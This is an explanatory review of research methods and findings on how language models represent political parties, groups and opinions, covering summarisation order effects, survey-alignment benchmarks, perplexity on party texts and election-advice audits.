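When summarising a debate in one step, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones and left out many of those in the middle completely. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly.

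Adding an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change the effect of speaking order for any model, but it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall. By the same calculation, a speaker in the middle of a debate would score 0.28 with the instruction and 0.42 without it.

Summarising in stages worked better. The model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, so no speech appears in the middle of a long transcript. It then combines all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another and so on, and finally merges these into a summary of the debate. The scores became much more even, although for the Claude models this was partly because early speakers lost some of their advantage. Gemma 3's summaries still conveyed very little of what anyone said.

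Order does not always matter, as Huang and colleagues found for news summaries. One likely reason is that several articles about an event repeat the same facts, so a summary can include those facts even if the model makes little use of one article. A speaker's contribution usually appears in only one place in a transcript, and the parliamentary measure counts it only if the summary names the speaker.

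### Party and language gaps that remained

Summarising in stages did not remove the differences between parties. Cunningham and colleagues found that, after allowing for speaking order, most models represented left-of-centre groups better than other groups. The pattern was clearest for the Claude models. For Phi-4, it was measurable only with staged summaries, because the one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

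The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. It is harder to judge whether the models also misstated some groups more than others, because the researchers gave a speaker missing from the summary a precision of 1, since the summary attributed nothing false to them. Groups that the models often left out therefore look more accurately reported than they were.

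The regression controlled for speaking order but not for the length or content of the speeches. A long speech contains more that a summary can omit, and a speech with one clear proposal is easier to summarise than one with many side remarks. If these features vary by party, they could explain some of the gap. The study is still better evidence of a party difference than a count of sentences, because it compares each summary with what the members said.

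Coverage was also worse for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the model worked from the official English translation. The researchers suggest that the translations may have lost information, since many passed through a third language first. The software that compares the texts is also less reliable for these languages, so the models may account for only part of the gap.

### Minority opinions in large deliberations

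Governments and citizens' assemblies may want summaries of thousands of comments, which are too many for a summary to name every speaker. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized Americans' answers to ten questions. For the study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary reflected it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a person would rate a summary.

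For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 opinions each and defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Second, they used software to find the 10% of opinions least like others with the same stance or topic.

Self-described minorities scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the question of whether current US tariff policy would help or harm the country. That is about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale. The gap was about 0.02 on the question of how AI had changed people's lives. The average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04 for the opinions that the software picked out. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance does not explain the results.

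The two definitions of a minority picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something uncertain but common, such as that it was too early to judge the tariffs. The software found unusual comments, such as one about using AI for help with fermenting kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out. Neither definition corresponds to a political group, so the gaps in coverage don't show that the models neglected supporters of smaller parties.

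The scoring model is another reason for caution, because its scores for how well summaries represented people correlated only at about 0.5 with human ratings. If it tends to give vague opinions low scores whatever the summary says, it would produce a gap for people who are unsure of their views.

The researchers also tested whether the order of the opinions mattered for two models and found no consistent effect, even with 1,000 opinions in the list. This fits the repetition explanation, because common opinions will appear throughout a long list.

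### Factions within Swiss parties

Coverage can also be measured within a single party. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) compared official press releases from six Swiss parties with statements written by a language model. The comparison covered twelve proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

He built a software agent for each of 138 members of parliament. Each agent draws on its member's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For each proposal, the agents of one party state their positions, and another model writes four candidate statements of up to 200 tokens each. The agents rate and comment on the candidates, and the model revises them over five rounds.

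The groups here are factions, which an algorithm identifies from how members voted. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5 for how well it represents them. Every faction counts equally, whatever its size:

coverage = factions covered / all factions

coverage gap = average coverage of the four candidates − coverage of the press release

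A positive gap means that the generated statements covered more factions than the press release. The table shows how often the gap was clearly above zero after five rounds. It also shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched the ratings a model produced from the members' actual speeches about the same proposals.

| Party | Proposals with a clear improvement | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
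|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| FDP (liberals) | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party (right-wing) | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | not reported |

The agents represented members of the Centre and the Swiss People's Party poorly, so those results are weaker evidence than they look. When Gudiño-Rosero replaced the agents' ratings with the speech-based ones, the Centre still improved on 6 of 7 proposals, but the FDP improved on only 3 of 7.

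The comparison also favours the generated statements because the model revised them using comments from the same agents that later scored them, while the parties wrote their press releases for the public. A fairer test would use ratings from people or agents who had no part in the revisions, ideally the members themselves.

A higher score may not be better for voters. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a statement can present a minority's concerns as part of one shared view, which hides the disagreement. For example, the Centre's generated statement on a proposed climate fund adds arguments about local autonomy and duplicated funding that the press release lacks, but every argument supports the party's opposition to the fund, so a reader would not learn whether any party members had doubts.

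### When coverage and shares disagree

When posts overlap, a summary that covers each group's material equally can be very different from one that matches the groups' shares of the source. Suppose the ten left-wing posts in the invented example all make the same point, while each of the other ten makes a different one. A summary with one sentence per point has one sentence for the left, four for the centre and six for the right. Its Equal Coverage is zero, a perfect score, but half of the people who posted get only 9% of the text. To match the source shares, an 11-sentence summary would have to repeat the left's single point in five or six sentences.

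Real summaries show a similar disagreement. Li and colleagues scored individual summaries from four models on both Equal Coverage and a share-based measure. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.14 to −0.03 on political tweets and from 0.04 to 0.32 on news articles, so a good score on one measure is a poor predictor of a good score on the other. Mixtral 8x7B tied for the best Equal Coverage on the tweets but had the worst share-based score of all 13 models.

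Measuring coverage keeps repetition from crowding out distinct points, so it is the better measure for an official reading a summary of a public consultation, who needs to know every serious argument, including those few people made. Measuring shares of the text preserves a large group's claim to space, which matters more when readers are likely to take the amount of text as a sign of a view's support.

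Campaigns can also exploit each measure. A campaign that posts the same message a thousand times increases its source share, and therefore its space in a proportional summary. Under Equal Coverage, this repetition doesn't help, because one sentence reflects all the copies, but a campaign could get more space by spreading its posts over many separate points.

A summary could serve both purposes by giving each point one sentence and stating how many posts made that point. Neither measure would score such a summary higher. A sentence count doesn't include the stated numbers, and Li and colleagues' software removes phrases such as "the documents say" before it tests for entailment, so it probably wouldn't detect a summary that wrongly said "a few" instead of "most".

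## Model probabilities compared with public opinion and party texts

Instead of counting sentences, researchers can measure a model's political balance from its next-token probabilities, if the developer makes them available. They have used these probabilities to compare models' answers to survey questions with the public's, and to test whether a model assigns lower probability to some parties' texts than to others'. Neither use needs a classifier, and one reading gives the whole distribution without sampling noise. However, the probabilities may not predict what users see when a model writes freely.

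### OpinionQA

The best-known comparison with public opinion is OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns to privacy, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Catholics and people over 65. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs in four steps:

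1. Give the model a question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on.
2. Read the probability that the next token is each of these letters.
3. Drop the option to refuse and all other tokens, and scale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and people's answers, with neighbouring options one unit apart.

They chose Wasserstein distance because most survey options have a natural order. The score is then:

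alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the distance for a question and N is its number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 1. When the researchers give a model no hint about whom to imitate and compare its answers with those of the whole public or of one group, they call the score "representativeness".

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust the courts and offers four lettered answers. The model assigns the letters probabilities of 48%, 16%, 8% and 8%, and the other 20% goes to refusals and unrelated tokens.

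| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model, after scaling | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the public and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for the model. The distance is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, and the alignment is 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87. A model that always gave every option 25% would also score 0.87 here, while one that put all its probability on the public's favourite answer, "a fair amount", would score 0.77.

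### Which groups the 2023 models matched

All nine models were further from the US public than any of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The table shows scores by political ideology for two OpenAI models. The older one, davinci, is a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to continue text from the internet. The newer one, text-davinci-003, also went through post-training, in which developers use example answers and people's ratings to turn a base model into an assistant.

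| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's answers were almost equally close to those of liberals and conservatives, while those of the post-trained model, text-davinci-003, were closer to liberals'. But text-davinci-003 matched every group less closely than the base model did, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and no large group of people is that unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues found that it came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, with over 99% approval of Joe Biden, for example, and so didn't reflect the disagreement among liberals. On religion, it matched conservatives best. Because text-davinci-003 came from a different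 base model, the differences between the two models may not be due to post-training alone.

The researchers single out people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers as poorly represented by every model. Orthodox Christians scored lower than widowed people and people over 65 with all nine models, but few Americans are Orthodox, and small samples inflate distances. Very conservative people had the lowest score of any group with text-davinci-003. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually raised its score for that group a little, but the differences between groups remained.

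The results give readers reason to be wary of the score. The smallest model, ada, scored highest for nearly every group, although it has only 350 million parameters and was surely not the best informed about American opinion. As the example about the courts shows, a model can score well just by spreading its answers across the options.

### Distributional pluralism in newer models

These models are now of historical interest only, but the idea behind the test, distributional pluralism, is still in use. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues defined it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) as the match between a model's answers and a population's.

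The definition requires a reference population, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people give each answer, and that a model matching the population would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Whether models should match public opinion at all is a separate question.

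One study tested the hypothesis that post-training reduces distributional pluralism by comparing several base models with their post-trained versions on international survey questions. The post-trained versions were further from people's answers in every case. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26.

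*Emulate or Estimate?* found the same pattern in 2026 with newer models. It used 59 economic questions from one of the Pew polls in OpinionQA and three pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The researchers had each model answer in its own words, as if in an interview, and another model matched the replies to the survey's options. Separately, they asked the models to state what percentage of people chose each option. The table shows the average distances for the general public and six groups, converted to OpinionQA's scale.

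| | Sampled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Post-trained versions | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Equal split, for comparison | 0.81 | 0.81 |

When they answered as individuals, the post-trained models were no closer to the public than an equal split. But when asked to estimate the public's percentages, two of the three were more accurate than an equal split, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of all. A model can therefore predict how opinion divides without dividing its own answers that way. The base models' advantage is also smaller than it looks, because they beat the equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance. The survey dates from 2019, so some of the error may come from changes in opinion since then.

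### Why post-training narrows the answers

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain the narrowing with a standard result. A common form of post-training rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal outcome of such training is:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a base model gives two answers 50% each, and raters like one slightly more, so its reward is 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the split becomes 73/27. With β at 50, it becomes 99/1, so a slight preference among raters can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

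The tests used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with questions about everyday decisions that had two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Training a model towards one side soon made it choose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life the training had not covered. More training also made the models worse at choosing the other side's answer when told to, mainly because they could no longer identify it.

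The researchers deliberately trained on a single one-sided signal, so the results show that post-training can narrow a model's views, but not how much it has done so in any commercial model. To counter the narrowing, they also tried setting a target distribution of views and training the model to stay close to it while still improving its answers in other respects. This moved the models' views towards the target, so the narrowing is at least partly due to the choice of training objective.

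### From many answers to one

A model whose answers no longer vary may still present several views if it puts them all in the same answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) reports this for Meta's Llama 2. Lake and colleagues asked the base model and its chat version 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, five times each. GPT-4 labelled every reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

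The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer often changed from one sample to the next. The chat version mostly gave both sides, and did so consistently. Its replies averaged 412 words, and the base model's averaged 37. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism, which means presenting the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer. In a related test, the chat version's replies covered most of the useful content that the base model produced over several attempts.

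Apart from GPT-3.5, the models tested had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that tests like these, which measure variety, can detect narrower answers but can't identify which views have disappeared.

The shift makes the representation gap depend heavily on the unit of counting. Suppose 60% of the public would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and a chatbot always answers it with six sentences for yes and four for no.

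- **Counting sentences**, the chatbot matches the public exactly, with a total variation distance of 0.
- **Forcing a choice**, it may pick yes every time, which gives a distance of 0.40.
- **Labelling whole answers**, every reply is "both", an option that nobody in the survey had, and the distance is 1, the largest possible.

OpinionQA requires models to choose an option for each question. Its low scores for post-trained models are good evidence that these models pick the same option repeatedly, but they provide little information about models that decline to choose when users let them. For chatbots that write long answers, counting the views within each answer is closer to measuring what a reader gets.

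### Do the answers depend on the wording?

Critics of survey tests object that a model's choice may reflect the form of the question more than its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. All the models strongly favoured the option labelled "A", whatever it stood for. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were split almost equally among the options, even on questions where nearly all Americans give the same answer.

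Some differences between groups may therefore arise because a model that splits its answers equally will seem to best represent the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the example about the courts, an equal split scores 0.87 for the public, but only 0.63 for a group that answers 70/20/10/0. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this also accounted for the ranking of groups in opinion surveys. The order of the answer options can also create false certainty, since a model that always picks "A" seems completely certain when tested in one order, but its answers are equally split across all orders.

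In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made a similar case against the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and no neutral option. When the ten models they tested were not told to choose an option, they often gave no valid answer. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63% contained arguments for both sides.

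They then forced two models to choose an answer and changed the wording of the question slightly, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. Different wordings moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Open-ended questions produced answers that differed from the forced choices.

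The political positions of newer models still depend on how the question is asked. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that language, phrasing and the order of options all shifted the positions of the seven models it tested with more than a billion parameters. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared a multiple-choice format with two open-ended ones for Gemma 3 12B and found the same political stance across all three in only 48.9% of cases. The paper notes that some of this disagreement may come from how the open-ended replies were labelled.

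Defenders reply that researchers can average over orders and wordings, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held up when they changed the prompt and the order of the options. *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers out of ten open models. The choice of method made a significant difference, but restricting the models to the listed options produced the answers closest to people's, so free text is not automatically the better test. Dierking and colleagues trained their models only on multiple-choice questions, and the trained view also appeared in free text, so the two formats have at least something in common.

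Another reply is that a model's overall leaning stays the same even when individual answers change. Both models tested by Röttger and colleagues stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political compass under every wording. Chen and Elderson Nosti had models vote on real parliamentary motions and found that rephrasing sometimes flipped smaller models' votes but didn't change the ideological pattern.

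This reply is convincing for claims about which way a model leans. It is much less convincing for claims about proportional coverage, because measuring a representation gap requires the size of each share, and that size changes with the wording. The finding that a model is closer to liberals than to conservatives can hold despite a good deal of noise, but the finding that it under-represents conservatives by 12 points probably can't, unless the researchers report the range over many wordings.

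### Perplexity and party texts

Researchers can avoid survey questions by measuring the probability a model assigns to parties' own texts. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did this in 37 languages, using party manifestos and speeches from national parliaments and the European Parliament. Their ten models were base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

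Their main measure is perplexity. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives probability P:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then P, the probability of the whole text, is 1/64. Its base-2 logarithm is −6, so the average is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token were drawn from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict.

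Lerner and Yvon consider a model fair if it assigns equal probability to every party's texts. To compare party families across languages, they measured predictability in bits per character instead of bits per token. They also matched the lengths of the parties' texts, because longer texts are easier to predict per character. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how predictable their manifestos were. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so a fair model would average 2.0 for every family.

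| Party family | Average points, range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

If the ranking in each language were random, a family's average over ten languages would typically differ from 2.0 by about 0.45. The scores of the left and the liberals are therefore consistent with chance, but those of the nationalists and the social democrats are not. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten processed the same manifestos.

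Ranks also don't show how large the differences between parties are. In Portugal, manifesto sentences from the far-right party Chega averaged 141 bits under the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, 21% more than the 117 bits for the Socialist Party. In parliamentary speeches, Chega's average was 14% higher than the Socialist Party's, and the averages for the left-wing Livre and the conservative CDS were slightly higher than Chega's.

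In the European Parliament results, perplexity doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right either. With the same model, the two largest groups, the centre-left and the centre-right, had perplexities of 17.7 and 17.8. The Eurosceptic right-wing group EFD had 17.9, lower than the liberals at 20.6 and the Greens at 21.0. Members without a group had 21.7, close to the Greens.

Post-training hardly changed the ranking of the groups in the European Parliament. Within each model family, perplexities before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.97, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences between groups come from pretraining. This need not contradict the large effects of post-training on survey answers, because teaching a model which answer to give may have little effect on how well it predicts a politician's next word.

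### Is unequal likelihood a representation gap?

Perplexities don't add up to one as shares do, so one model can assign a higher probability to every party's texts than another model does. A high perplexity on a party's texts also doesn't mean that a model will leave that party out. A chatbot can give Chega a fifth of a summary in its own plain words, even if Chega's wording is hard for it to predict.

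A bigger difficulty is that some texts are harder for any reader to predict. A party's texts will have low perplexity if they repeat slogans, and high perplexity if they use unusual words, name obscure people or jump between subjects. Even a model trained on equal amounts of text from every party would show these differences, so it would be unfair by the equal-likelihood standard even though it measured them correctly.

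The pattern could still come from the training data. If nationalist parties' texts, or texts like them, are rare in that data, models will predict them less well. Lerner and Yvon could not check this because the developers have not released the data. The pattern's consistency across languages doesn't rule out this explanation, since nationalist manifestos may be scarce and also share an unusual style.

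The best reason to care about perplexity is its connection with the quality of a model's work. Lerner and Yvon compared the eight groupings in the European Parliament and found that models tended to translate speeches worse when they assigned the texts lower probability. When perplexity was measured on the text alone, its rank correlations with one measure of translation quality ranged from −0.43 to −0.88. Four of the ten correlations were statistically significant, which with only eight groupings requires a correlation stronger than about −0.74. A party whose speeches are translated badly has a fair complaint about accuracy rather than its share of the coverage, whether the cause is scarce data or its own unusual prose.

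Unequal likelihood is better treated as a sign of a possible coverage gap than as proof of one. To test whether style explains the difference, researchers could rewrite every party's positions in the same plain style and at the same length, then measure the perplexities again. If the nationalist positions were still the least likely, their style could not be the reason.

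## Answers to voters' questions compared with polls, votes and news coverage

A voter who asks a chatbot "Who should I vote for?" supplies no articles or speeches whose balance the answer could match, so researchers who audit such answers usually compare them with polls, past election results or news coverage. They also have to decide which answers to collect, because a model can answer differently in the public app than through the API, which developers use to send it questions from their own programs, and the app can give two users different answers to the same question.

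### Neutral questions before the 2024 elections

Damião and colleagues published their audit in March 2026, using data mostly from 2024. In the week before the European election and the week before the American one, their bots (automated browsers that typed and scrolled at human speed) queried Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from 15 US counties and five EU countries: Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. The bots collected about 4,360 pages of search results. The chatbot sample was far smaller, with 128 answers about the European election and 77 about the American one. Copilot could search the web, but ChatGPT could not.

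The researchers asked the chatbots four questions about Europe in each country's main language: what the European Parliament's parties are, which European party is best, who would win and whom to vote for. They checked every European name by hand. For search engines, they counted only names in headlines and web addresses.

The audit sorts parties into five families. The mainstream right includes liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives, and the radical right also includes regionalist and religious parties. The audit excludes parties with no seats in the outgoing parliament, so attention to a new party could not affect the shares.

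The table shows each family's percentage share, calculated from the gaps that Damião and colleagues published. The last two columns show shares of seats, not votes.

| Family | Google | ChatGPT | Copilot | News coverage | Polls | 2019 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 11.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Mainstream left | 7.2 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Greens | 6.1 | 19.1 | 26.2 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
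| Mainstream right | 27.2 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| Radical right | 47.8 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 16.0 |

The radical right received nearly half of Google's mentions, 32 percentage points above its 2019 election result and 17 above its share of news coverage. The paper's text gives the gap from polls as 30 points, but its detailed results give 24.5, and only 24.5 is consistent with the poll shares implied by the results for the other search engines.

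ChatGPT also over-represented the radical right, by 17 points compared with the 2019 results and 10 compared with polls, but by only 2 compared with news coverage. News coverage itself gave the radical right 7.7 points more than polls did, which is about three quarters of ChatGPT's gap from polls. ChatGPT gave it another 2.3. This doesn't show that the news caused the gap, since ChatGPT could not look up the articles.

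Whether Copilot over-represents or under-represents the radical right depends on the reference. The radical right's share in Copilot's answers was 7 points higher than in the 2019 results, 8 points lower than in news coverage and almost exactly the same as in polls. The ranking of the two chatbots also depends on the reference. ChatGPT is closer to news coverage, with a total variation distance of 0.13 compared with 0.21 for Copilot, but Copilot is closer to equal shares, at 0.17 compared with 0.22 for ChatGPT.

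### What a plain list of groups would score

Some of ChatGPT's gap may come from answering a factual question correctly. The outgoing parliament had seven political groups, and a complete answer to "What are the European Parliament parties?" names each of them once. Two count as radical right and two as mainstream right in this audit, so such a list gives each of those families 29% of the mentions and each of the other three families 14%.

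Compared with polls, this list over-represents the radical right by 5 points and the Greens by 6. ChatGPT over-represented them by 10 and 11 points, so simply listing the groups could account for about half of each gap. ChatGPT's shares are closer to the list (a total variation distance of 0.10) than to any of the four references in the audit. The list can't explain Google's share of 48% for the radical right or ChatGPT's share of only 4% for the radical left.

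Researchers could avoid this problem by analysing the request for a list separately from the questions about which party is best or whom to vote for. A list should be complete, so it should name large and small groups equally often.

### Few answers and many refusals

The chatbot results are much less certain than the search results. Only 40% to 47% of ChatGPT's answers in each country named a party, politician or ideology, so most did not affect the shares.

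Because repeated answers to one question also tend to resemble each other, Damião and colleagues ran a second test that treated each question as one observation. In this test, none of ChatGPT's gaps from news coverage, polls or the 2019 results was statistically significant. Google's gaps for the radical right weren't significant either, but DuckDuckGo's and Yahoo's were, at 27 to 43 points. With four chatbot questions per country, the test could detect only large and consistent gaps, so the lack of significant gaps for ChatGPT is not evidence that its answers were balanced.

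The paper is also unclear about which model produced the European answers. Its text names GPT-4o, but its list of test settings gives GPT-3.5 and dates the API runs to June 2025, a year after the election. More than half of the European chatbot answers came through the API. Both models are now obsolete, so the uncertainty matters mainly to anyone repeating the audit.

The paper's two counts of refusals are also inconsistent. In one, ChatGPT's app refused 10% of the European questions and Copilot refused 20%. In the other, ChatGPT refused half of the questions in four of the five countries, and Copilot refused a quarter to a half, depending on the country. ChatGPT answered every question through the API.

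The audit also did not measure tone. Damião and colleagues acknowledge this but cite research showing that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. Even so, a voter learns something different from an answer that calls a party dangerous than from one that calls it the best choice.

### Two parties and fifteen issues

In the United States, ChatGPT split its mentions evenly between Democrats and Republicans, though it rarely mentioned either. Republicans received 51% of Google's mentions. The researchers report that Google over-represented Republicans by 3.6 points and Democrats by 0.1 points compared with state polls.

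Both gaps can be positive only because the two parties' poll shares add up to about 96%, not 100%. The remaining respondents were probably undecided or preferred other candidates. Scaling the poll shares up to 100% lowers the Republican gap to 1.8 points and the Democratic gap to −1.8 points.

The audit also tracked 15 election issues. In Google's results, 83% of the mentions were of issues that mattered slightly more to Republicans. The most mentioned of these was the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, and leaving it out reduced the figure to 62%. ChatGPT's mentions were 39% Republican issues, 39% Democratic issues and 22% neutral ones. These shares measure which issues were mentioned, not support for either side, since an answer that mentions immigration may favour more of it or less.

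### Chatbots as Dutch voting aids

Dutch voters can use online voting aids such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which compare their opinions with the parties' positions. Before the election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with these two aids. Its press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives their separate shares as 30% and 25%.

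Other parties, such as the liberal D66 and VVD, came first much less often. Four parties, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) notes that this was true even when a voter's positions perfectly matched the party's.

The comparison with voting aids implies a different reference from those of Damião and colleagues. A voting aid should name the party that best fits the person asking, however small that party is. Each party's reference share is then the fraction of test voters whose opinions fit that party best, so the shares depend on which test voters the auditor invents.

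Suppose an auditor writes 100 voter profiles, ten for each of ten parties. Any two parties should then come first in 20 cases, so if two of them come first in 56, their combined gap is 36 points. If the auditor instead writes more profiles for popular parties, so that 35 of the 100 fit those two, and they still come first in 56, the gap is 21 points.

The gap also gives a minimum for the number of wrong recommendations. With ten profiles per party, at least 36 of the 100 voters must have received a recommendation that didn't fit them. The real number could be much higher, because mistakes can cancel out. If a chatbot's only mistakes were to recommend GroenLinks-PvdA to every PVV voter and PVV to every GroenLinks-PvdA voter, each party's share would still be correct. For voting aids, the fraction of voters who get the right party is therefore a better measure than the parties' shares.

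Dutch News adds that the chatbots tended to recommend the PVV to voters who preferred any right-wing party, and GroenLinks-PvdA to voters who preferred any left-wing party. They may have identified which side a voter was on and then named that side's best-known party. Counting only first places exaggerates this concentration. If a chatbot ranks the VVD a close second to the PVV for every right-wing voter, the VVD gets no first places.

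Popularity doesn't fully explain the results either. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported that the PVV led the polls, but that GroenLinks-PvdA and the CDA seemed to be catching up. The chatbots often recommended GroenLinks-PvdA but almost never the CDA.

D66 won the most support. According to the Dutch national election study, NKO's *Veelstemmig*, 40% of voters chose their party on election day or in the few days before it, and D66 did well among them. An auditor who used mid-October polls as the reference would have given D66 a smaller share than it eventually won.

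### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

Some audits of chatbot answers about the November 2026 US midterms measured accuracy instead of party shares. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for example, found that GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete information in 89% of its responses and Muse Spark in 61%.

The research group Convovo tested for favouritism instead. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the group asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 on 21 October to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 races. It used the same request for both models and told them not to hedge or just describe both sides. The request named the race but didn't list the candidates, and the models could search the web. Convovo asked about each race three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model.

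| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Remaining answers | 13 | 24 |
| Leading party's share of major-party picks | 97% | 92% |
| Leading party's share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

The choice of reference hardly matters here, because equal shares, recent national votes and polls would all give each major party roughly half of the picks. Both models were more than 40 percentage points away from that. Refusals reduce the leading party's share of all answers, but the imbalance between the parties remains.

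An audit that combined the two models' answers would hide most of the imbalance, because together they picked Democrats 1,168 times and Republicans 981 times (54% to 46%). Most people ask only one chatbot, so almost nobody would see this combined split.

The results are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the request ruled out any answer that covered both candidates. A slight preference, applied each time, could therefore determine the model's choice in almost every race. If so, the 479 races are more like repeats of one question than independent tests.

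Convovo also ran the test without web search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the request. Grok refused all three requests in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed both the search setting and the information in the request, so the test can't show which change made Grok refuse.

### The API and the app

Convovo reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question that the models had often answered through the API. Apps add their own instructions, tools and safeguards to a model, and developers who build products on the API can add different ones. The 97% therefore describes GPT-6.1 Sol's answers through the API when pressed to choose, not what ChatGPT's users usually see.

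For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers collected 576 answers from people's own ChatGPT accounts to requests for voting advice. The software that rated the answers found an outright recommendation in only two. In Convovo's test, GPT-6.1 Sol named a candidate in 78% of its answers. The Princeton questions did not forbid hedging, so the wording probably accounts for some of the difference.

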